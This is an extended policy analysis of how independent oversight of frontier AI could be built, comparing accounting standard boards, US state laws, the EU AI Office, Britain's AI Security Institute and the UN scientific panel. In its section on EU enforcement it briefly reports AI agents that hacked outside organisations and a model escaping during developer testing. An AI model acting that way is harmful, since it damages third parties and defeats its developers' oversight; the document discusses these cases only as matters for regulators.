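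| Plan | Who would pay | Government supervisor | Power over a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | AI companies | A federal department, such as Commerce or Energy | Developers certify that they followed their own safety framework | A proposal |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly AI companies | The federal government | None at first, then a compulsory test | A proposal, and the model for the companies' authority |
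| Treasury-backed draft order | Undecided | The SEC, in the July version | Undecided | Unsigned |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Its founding companies, presumably | None | None announced | Not yet launched |
| White House accord | Each company, for its own controls | None | None | Signed, but not legally binding |

### The accounting model

Gadinis argued in September that any federal AI agency would answer to the president, and he thinks accountants solved this problem long ago. In his view, AI companies already govern themselves in some detail. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, and it once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies still need an outsider to confirm that they followed their procedures. OpenAI relied on a nonprofit board to check its chief executive, and Gadinis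 writes that the board "dissolved on contact with him".

He therefore wants a written standard for frontier labs and independent auditors who check each lab against it. His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. Professional accounting bodies set up its predecessor in London in 1973, and it operated as a club of those bodies for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants gave the work to a new board, whose members served full-time, cut ties with their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards. The United States has a board of the same type, the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

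The reform did more to separate the board's members from the industry than to separate its funding, since the large accounting firms kept contributing to the foundation. But an accountant who has left her firm to work full-time for the board has much less reason to favour the firm than one who still works there. Many industry representatives on an AI standards board would still be working for their companies.

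In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, formed a monitoring board. Gadinis says the only power it took was a veto over who sits on the standards board. But under the foundation's constitution, the monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who then appoint the people who write the standards. A government that wanted a particular rule would have to change the trustees first, which takes years and needs the agreement of other governments.

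The standards board only writes the accounting rules. Each company hires an accounting firm to check its accounts, national regulators pursue companies that break the rules, and other public bodies inspect the accounting firms. A similar system for AI would need people to do all of these jobs, and someone to write the rules for auditors. Without agreed methods, two honest auditors could examine the same lab and reach opposite conclusions. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposed a board that would develop auditing methods and update them as the technology changed.

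### Political pressure on accountants

Politicians have overruled private standard-setters several times despite having no formal power over their decisions. In the early 1990s the US Financial Accounting Standards Board wanted companies to count the stock options they gave executives as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Technology companies objected, and in May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the idea. The resolution had no legal force, but the board dropped the plan that December and didn't make the change until 2004.

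The international board gave in to political pressure faster during the financial crisis. Its rules made banks report losses when the market price of certain investments fell. European leaders threatened to write an exemption into EU law, and in October 2008 the board let banks move some investments into categories where they did not have to report those losses. It skipped its usual public consultation and allowed banks to backdate the change to July. American legislators pressed the American board about similar rules at a hearing in March 2009, and that board loosened its guidance three weeks later.

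In each case, politicians threatened to stop using the standards or to replace them. Any private AI body whose rules matter because governments recognise them will be open to the same threat. Still, the pressure on accountants was public and took a Senate vote or a continent-wide banking crisis to produce, whereas the Commerce Department needed only a letter to force Fable offline.

Accounting also failed because of its ties to industry. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Arthur Andersen had a written standard to apply, but even a good standard is not much protection if the auditor depends on the client's fees. The Gujarat experiment found the same weakness in pollution auditors whom the plants chose and paid.

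Accounting standards govern how a company reports a loss, but don't forbid it to make one. An AI standard would also have to determine whether a company may release a model. That depends on how much danger is acceptable, so Gadinis's board would need a legislature to set the risk limit. The board could then work out what evidence a lab must produce to show that it has stayed within that limit.

### The regulator that inspects auditors

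Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 in response to Enron and other scandals. It is a private nonprofit that writes rules for auditors, inspects their work and fines them. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't rely on money from the audit firms it inspects. The SEC appoints its five members.

The PCAOB's record shows how much can go wrong even after a scandal has led to reform. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors choose risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Some former PCAOB employees also joined the accounting firm KPMG and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. A former employee of an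 AI evaluator could do similar damage by leaking secret test questions.

The PCAOB has been much less successful at staying out of politics. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on double job protection, the SEC has been able to remove its members at will. The SEC replaced the entire board in December 2017, dismissed the chair in June 2021 and pushed out the next chair in July 2025. Each change came within a year of the White House changing parties. The KPMG scandal was another reason for the 2017 change, but Hanretty and Koop count a new chief soon after a change of government as a sign of weak independence, and this has happened at the PCAOB three times in a row.

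In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC as part of a large budget bill. The board survived that attempt because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't qualify for the special procedure Congress was using to pass the bill.

The PCAOB is legally private and has guaranteed funding, but politicians' appointees choose and remove its members directly, which seems to have mattered more than its legal form. An AI audit regulator would be safer if its supervisor could only veto trustees, as in international accounting. But the PCAOB can punish people, and courts may insist on closer government control of a body with that power.

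### State laws and inspectors

State officials can punish companies without answering to the president. *Slaughter* concerns the president's executive power under the US Constitution and doesn't restrict how a state organises its own government. A state could therefore create a commission whose members are protected from at-will removal, which Congress probably can't do.

California already has a politically independent regulator for electricity, gas and some transport, the Public Utilities Commission. The governor appoints its five members to staggered six-year terms. Only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote in both houses, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. These rules give commissioners strong protection from the governor, but not from industry pressure. In 2014, four years after a Pacific Gas and Electric pipeline exploded and killed eight people, emails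 showed that the company's executives had lobbied the commission over which judge would hear one of their cases.

The states have not yet built anything like this for AI, but they have passed laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, which may worry more about damage to its reputation.

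Illinois has gone furthest. In July 2026, its governor signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. California moved in the same direction in September 2026 when, in Gadinis's words, it "registered the inspectors". He asks what standard those inspectors will apply. If each lab writes its own safety framework, an inspector can check only whether the lab followed it.

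Some scholars want states to rely much more on private inspectors. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the state decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations, which compete for business, to certify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield developed this idea as "regulatory markets", Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and a nonprofit called Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that labs understand frontier AI better than legislators do, so legislators should specify the results they want and let specialists work out how to test for them.

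Competition should make inspectors faster and better informed, but if developers choose their own inspectors, it also rewards the least demanding ones. The state could then lose much of its control, even though it set the goals and issued the licences, because most of what it knew about the labs would come from people the labs had hired. The obvious remedy is for the state to assign inspectors by lot. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Anthropic's own policy proposals include random assignment. A lottery is worthwhile only if there are enough qualified auditors, and Illinois has until 2028 to find them.

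State officials are also politicians, or work for them. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, and an ambitious one might sue an unpopular AI company shortly before an election. But a company that thought one state was treating it unfairly could compare that state's reasons with another's. And no single person can fire the officials of California, New York and Illinois, whereas a president can fire every federal commissioner.

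Washington can still take AI regulation away from the states. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to stop states from regulating AI separately and to prepare for federal pre-emption. That work was still incomplete by May 2026, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law. The president can use one to direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but otherwise needs Congress, which had not passed a general ban on state AI laws by early December. If Congress adopted the three-year freeze from the Trahan and Obernolte draft in 2027, it could stop Illinois's audits before they started.

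The case for federal pre-emption of state AI laws is stronger than its supporters' motives sometimes suggest. A developer is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for Illinois, so the strictest large state may set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. States also lack the classified knowledge that federal agencies use to test for weapons risks. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which state laws serve as a bridge to a national standard and the federal government handles national security tests. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals. The companies' willingness to accept state laws weakens the claim that those laws are unworkable, although large companies can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

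### What would make membership binding

A private body can recruit members without legal backing, but it has trouble keeping them when its rules become expensive. The American electricity industry relied on voluntary standards for decades. Utilities created a reliability council in 1968, after a blackout in the north-east, but were free to ignore the standards it wrote. In August 2003 a much larger blackout cut off about 50 million people, which led Congress to make reliability standards compulsory in 2005. The council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, can now fine utilities under federal supervision. Google's June plan cites this corporation as a model for FARO. It works as a model partly because its standards are no longer voluntary.

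Companies could try to enforce a standard by refusing to deal with anyone who broke it, but competition law makes that risky. Cloud providers, for example, might decline to host an uncertified model. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic organised a boycott of a rival through a body they had founded, they could be sued for acting as a "cartel", the word Gomez used. Government supervision gives a self-regulator some protection from such claims, which is another reason complete independence from government is hard to combine with real power.

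Insurers and customers can apply pressure more safely, since each decides for itself whom to deal with. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded a private institute to inspect one another's plants, and their insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. Banks could similarly refuse to buy AI models that had not passed an audit. Such pressure works best for harms that fall on the insurer or the buyer. A bank will pay for evidence that a model won't leak its customers' data, but has much less reason to pay for evidence that the model won't help a stranger make a weapon.

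Dangers like that require a statute, which could bind companies to the standard without making them join the organisation that writes it. Congress or a large state would require every frontier developer to pass a yearly audit against a recognised standard, and would recognise only standards from a full-time board whose members had given up their ties to AI companies. A compulsory levy would pay for the board, and the state would assign the auditors. Meta could then decline to join its rivals' authority and still face the same audit, and Cohere would not need its competitors' permission to sell a model.

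An elected or appointed official would still decide which standard to recognise, and could use that power to demand changes, as the SEC did when it refused to recognise the international accounting rules before 2001. But withdrawing recognition from a standard already in use would change the rules for every developer, so it would be a clumsy way to protect one company from a bad result or punish another.

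## European, British and United Nations bodies

*Trump v. Slaughter* binds only American courts, so the European Union and Britain could still give an AI regulator the protections that Congress probably can't. By late 2026 neither had done so. The EU's main AI regulator is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and Britain's evaluator is part of a government department. The UN's scientific panel is more independent of governments than either, but it can only write reports.

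| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The EU AI Act and a Commission decision | None of its own | A General Assembly resolution |
| Who chooses its people | The Commission | The science department | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Powers | Demand information, test models, restrict sales, fine developers | Test models if the developer agrees | Publish reports |
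| Who can change its work | The Commission, within the limits of the Act | Ministers | The General Assembly |
| Conduct by late 2026 | Questioned developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Tested models, under a new name and a narrower remit | Published a preliminary report |

### The European AI Office

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission set up the AI Office to enforce the Act. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of the department for digital policy and subject to that department's annual plan. The Office takes its officials from the department's existing staff and its operating money from an EU programme for digital technology.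 The decision does not specify how long the Office's head serves or when the Commission may dismiss that person.

Legally, the AI Office is barely separate from the European Commission. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Commission, most of whose 27 members are former ministers or other politicians, would therefore decide whether to fine OpenAI.

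The Office must also promote the industry it regulates. Its tasks include speeding up the use of trustworthy AI and helping the EU's competitiveness and growth. The decision doesn't rank these aims against enforcement. Paul Tucker found the same fault in the law governing the American securities regulator.

The EU treaty forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. A French minister who wanted gentle treatment for Mistral, a French AI developer, could lobby the Commission but couldn't give the Office an order. Few national agencies have that much protection from their own ministers. But the treaty rule doesn't protect the Office from pressure by the commissioners themselves.

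The Office gained its main powers on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

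The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 after a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only the AI Office may supervise an AI product built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The Office also has sole authority to supervise AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include some systems that banks and police forces provide.

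This centralisation stops a company from moving to the member state with the most lenient regulator. It also means that a company or government seeking leniency has to persuade one office instead of 27. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act. The Office must answer within four months and explain any refusal, which at least leaves a written record among officials.

Under the amendments, the Office is to have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it is not guaranteed any particular sum. It may recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. That is safer than taking fees from companies seeking approval. But if the recovered money goes into the Office's own budget, the Office will bear the cost only of investigations that clear the company, which could give it a financial reason to find violations.

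### The EU's scientific panel

Sixty outside experts advise the Office and can warn it about dangerous models. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission, no more than three come from any one country, and most work in universities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the experts may not take instructions from anyone and must each publish a declaration of interests.

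The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a model by simple majority (31 votes if everyone takes part). An alert allows the Commission to demand documents, test the model or ask the developer for changes, but doesn't oblige it to. If at least 20 members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Office can refuse the request. The experts can therefore make it embarrassing to ignore a danger, as long as the public hears about the alert. Members who want a second term may still hesitate to support an alert, since the Commission decides whether to reappoint them.

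The panel's rules are stricter about industry. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes a ban on members who are employees of a model developer or "in a contractual relationship" with one. The wording seems to cover members' own contracts but not those of an organisation they founded. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, one of the panel's 60 members, co-founded Apollo Research, which works inside OpenAI under an agreement. A tighter ban would exclude some of the few people who have tested frontier models closely, so it is probably better to publish such ties and keep those members out of cases about the companies concerned.

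### National authorities and "complete independence"

Each EU country also needs its own authorities for the AI products that the Office doesn't supervise. *Article 70* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them enough money and expert staff, and report on both every two years. The article doesn't specify who appoints their leaders or who can dismiss them.

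Before the EU AI Act passed, Bassini (2023) argued in *Which Governance for AI?* that every country should create a dedicated AI authority, because existing regulators would each see only part of the problem. He traces Europe's independent regulators to a wish to limit political influence over markets that the state had once controlled. EU governments have been slow to set up any kind of authority for AI. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their contact point, according to a Chinese news report that cites the European Parliament's researchers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

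An EU court ruling on privacy regulators suggests how strictly "independently" could be interpreted. EU law required these regulators to act with "complete independence". In every German state, however, the state government supervised the authority that checked how private companies handled personal data, and could influence or even replace its decisions. The European Commission sued Germany, which argued that the law required independence from the companies and that government supervision was merely the administration checking itself.

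In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU Court of Justice sided with the Commission. The court noted that a state government might be a partner in a company's data project, might want the data for taxation or policing, or might favour a company that mattered to the local economy. It didn't find that any German government had interfered for such reasons, but held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough, because a regulator might comply in advance with what it expected its supervisors to want. The public also had to see the regulator as "above any suspicion of partiality".

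All three motives exist in AI policy. Governments buy AI models, use them in policing and defence, and compete for AI companies' investment. Studies that count dismissals would also miss officials who comply in advance.

Germany's main defence was that democracy requires officials who can interfere with citizens and companies to answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. John Roberts reasoned similarly in *Slaughter*, but the European judges rejected the argument. They wrote that a parliament or government can still appoint the regulator's leaders, and that legislators can define its powers and require it to report to them. Courts can check that it obeys the law. The two courts were interpreting different texts, and the EU directive expressly demanded independence. Still, the European ruling undermines the claim that democracy itself requires political control of regulators.

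Judges might read the AI Act less strictly because it leaves out the word "complete", and because the 2010 ruling relied partly on the regulators' role as guardians of a fundamental right. Enforcement through the courts is also slow. The Commission first wrote to Germany in July 2005 and won in March 2010. The privacy blogger Dissent (2011) reports in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority* that the Commission was still formally asking Germany to comply in April 2011. An AI company could release many models in that time.

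The AI Office would plainly fail the independence test applied in the case that the Commission won against Germany. This doesn't make the Office unlawful, because the Act's duty of independence applies only to national authorities.

### Trade pressure on the Commission

The Commission also negotiates trade deals for the whole EU, so the same commissioners may have to decide whether to fine an American AI company and how to respond to American tariffs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from entering the United States over the EU's rules for online platforms. Breton had signed the decision that created the AI Office.

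It is hard to tell whether such pressure has affected enforcement of the AI Act. The Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Three weeks later, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The decision to start with two of America's best-known AI companies suggests that the Commission was not simply afraid of Washington.

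However, the July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which is consistent with only eight countries having named a contact point. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament also worried that the Office would stop at asking questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they urged EU leaders to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

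Slow progress could have innocent explanations. The Office has few evaluators, and the incidents were only a few months old. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. According to Euronews, the difficulty is whether it covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission has a weak legal case or has become afraid to act.

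By the standard of the 2010 ruling, the risk of political pressure is enough, and nobody would need to prove that the pressure had worked. That risk exists because officials who want an agreement with Washington have a reason to time a fine on OpenAI carefully. The Commission hoped that the Democrats' victories in November's congressional elections would make a global AI agreement easier to reach, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. A separate EU agency would also hear complaints from American diplomats, but it could not drop a fine in exchange for a lower tariff, because it would have no say over tariffs.

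### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI evaluator began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the science department, DSIT. No law defines its tasks, protects its head or guarantees its budget, so its independence depends on ministers' restraint and on how much they value its reputation.

In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes like fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services.

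The narrower focus may have been wise, because the institute has scarce skills in testing for catastrophic dangers and other British regulators already deal with discrimination. But Kyle could drop a whole category of harm without a vote in Parliament, just as Trump's officials could change the American centre without one in Congress. The outcome was much better in Britain, where the institute continued to publish and its budget grew, but its legal protection was no stronger.

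Five months before the change, the Tony Blair Institute had warned against defining the evaluator's role only in terms of national security. It wanted an Act of Parliament to make the evaluator an arm's-length body, a public organisation outside its parent department with its own leadership. The evaluator would have "operational freedom" but no regulatory powers. One model was the National Data Guardian, who gives guidance on health data and is independent of the health department by statute, while the Information Commissioner has the power to enforce. The institute thinks the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was less effective because the government never carried out its plan to make the Centre independent.

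A British government usually controls the House of Commons, so it could still change such a law, but it would have to do so in public and the process would take months. The institute might lose some of its influence in exchange for this protection. Its staff can now take an alarming result to a minister the same day, and ministers may be readier to fund a body they regard as their own. A statute would also not improve access to models unless it required developers to cooperate.

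According to press reports from 2024, DSIT planned a bill that would make the institute an arm's-length body and turn developers' voluntary safety promises into legal duties. The bill fell behind schedule. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the consultation had been delayed and that the bill would probably be too narrow to deal with existing systems such as ChatGPT.

Many parliamentarians asked for something broader in 2026. According to Hansard, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, asked the government in June about the case for a single AI law covering every sector. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, he explains that his own bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps. He cites a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, that 89% of the public support an independent regulator. Coordination is a problem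 because at least 13 British regulators deal with AI and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging bill and an independent regulator to enforce it. More than 70 members of both houses had backed separate calls for legislation, and OpenAI also supported stronger rules, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

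These proposals are compatible. An arm's-length institute could test models and a separate regulator could act on the results. Cooperation would no longer be optional for developers. Holmes's authority would neither test models nor act on the results if it only coordinated the 13 existing regulators, since none of them is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release.

### The UN's scientific panel

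The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes no instructions from governments, but they appoint its members. The Secretary-General drew up a list of 40 experts, and the General Assembly appointed them, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI* (Xiong, 2026) reports that the US called the panel a "significant overreach". The US vote could not stop the panel, but it suggests that the government with the most influence over frontier developers may ignore what the panel writes.

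Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI panel, so they left the task to its co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and up to three vice-chairs. Oweke contrasts this with the UN-backed panels on climate and biodiversity, where all member governments meet to decide the rules on conflicts of interest, experts' roles and the approval of reports. The AI panel's leaders gained a lot of freedom from governments, but they had to design the safeguards on their own conduct, for a group that meets mostly online.

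The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report failed to establish the panel's independence from states or industry. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory group that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism comes from people who want it to succeed.

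Jason Tucker and his colleagues' most straightforward complaint is about funding and conflicts of interest. The panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth originally came from technology. It didn't disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the report contained no individual declarations. Tucker and his colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but it leaves readers unable to check, which matters because a few members work for big technology companies.

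The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the climate panel collects them in confidence and has a committee review them. The EU's AI panel publishes every member's declaration. Bengio also belongs to that panel, so people could look up his interests there when the UN report did not include them. The UN panel could publish its members' declarations within a week.

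The panel's staff are a harder problem. According to Oweke, governments wanted the staff to come from across the UN and were unwilling to give the job to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. By July the staff were nevertheless in that office, which has its own policies to promote. Staff who arrange the meetings and prepare the drafts can influence a report even if the experts approve every word.

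The critics also object that the panel warned against developers' assessments of their own models but relied on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do. This is partly unavoidable, because the panel cannot make a company hand over a model and the companies hold most of the data. But the panel could mark which findings are based only on a developer's claims.

Their last important complaint is that the panel played down disagreement. It presented a broad consensus and added that no member endorsed every point. Forty experts from different fields surely disagreed about specifics such as how likely a loss of control is, or whether existing harms deserve more attention than future ones. Deciding how much evidence is enough is partly a value judgement, so a government needs to know where the experts disagreed and why.

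### Who approves the final text

Scientists write the full assessment for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates from more than 100 countries go through the draft summary with the scientists who wrote it, and any government can object to a sentence. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full assessment.

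Governments use this power to remove things they find awkward. In 2014 they cut one summary's figures on emissions growth by country income group, since the figures might have affected who had to pay for reductions. The full report kept them. The process therefore preserves the evidence for anyone who reads the full report, but few ministers read it.

In return, a government that has approved a sentence can't easily call it propaganda later. Oil exporters have agreed in writing that humans are warming the planet, and their negotiators have to start from that position. An AI panel would benefit from that kind of commitment, especially from the United States and China.

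But approval takes time, and an IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years. A cycle that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would finish at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Every government could also veto a sentence about its own companies. The United States could object to a finding about OpenAI's models, and China to one about DeepSeek's.

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit on AI safety in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. About 30 governments name advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what to change, which makes the process much faster than the IPCC's. In December 2024, after they had finished the first full edition, OpenAI announced surprisingly strong test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a note about the results before the report came out the next month. Under the IPCC's procedure, every government would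 have had to agree to such a note.

The report's weakness is that no government has to accept its findings. A minister can welcome it at a summit and then ignore it, because his delegates only commented on it. The report also depends on Britain for its secretariat, which the AI Security Institute provides, so a British minister could weaken the next edition by moving a few civil servants to other work.

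| | IPCC summary | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say on the text | Governments and authors together | The chair and writers | The panel's members, though critics found the procedure unclear |
| Usual interval | Six or seven years | About a year | A year, with shorter briefs in between |
| Main strength | Governments have accepted the wording | Speed and frankness | Authority from the General Assembly without line-by-line approval |
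| Main weakness | One government can soften or delay a finding | Governments can ignore it | Its rules and members' interests were not public in July 2026 |

Bengio has a leading role in two of these efforts and a seat on the EU's panel. He is among the most respected researchers in the field, and the overlap saves time. But agreement among the three groups would count for less than agreement among independent ones, because they share people and probably much of the same evidence. Jason Tucker and his colleagues noticed that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe matched the research interests of some of the most prominent members of the body that wrote it. The emphasis may be right, but a government that doubts it would want to hear from people who started with other interests.

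The UN panel could borrow from both methods without giving governments a veto. It could invite every government to comment on the summary line by line, publish the comments with its replies, and leave the final decision to its members. A government that objected to a finding would have to explain why in public, and one that stayed silent would find it harder to dismiss the finding a year later.
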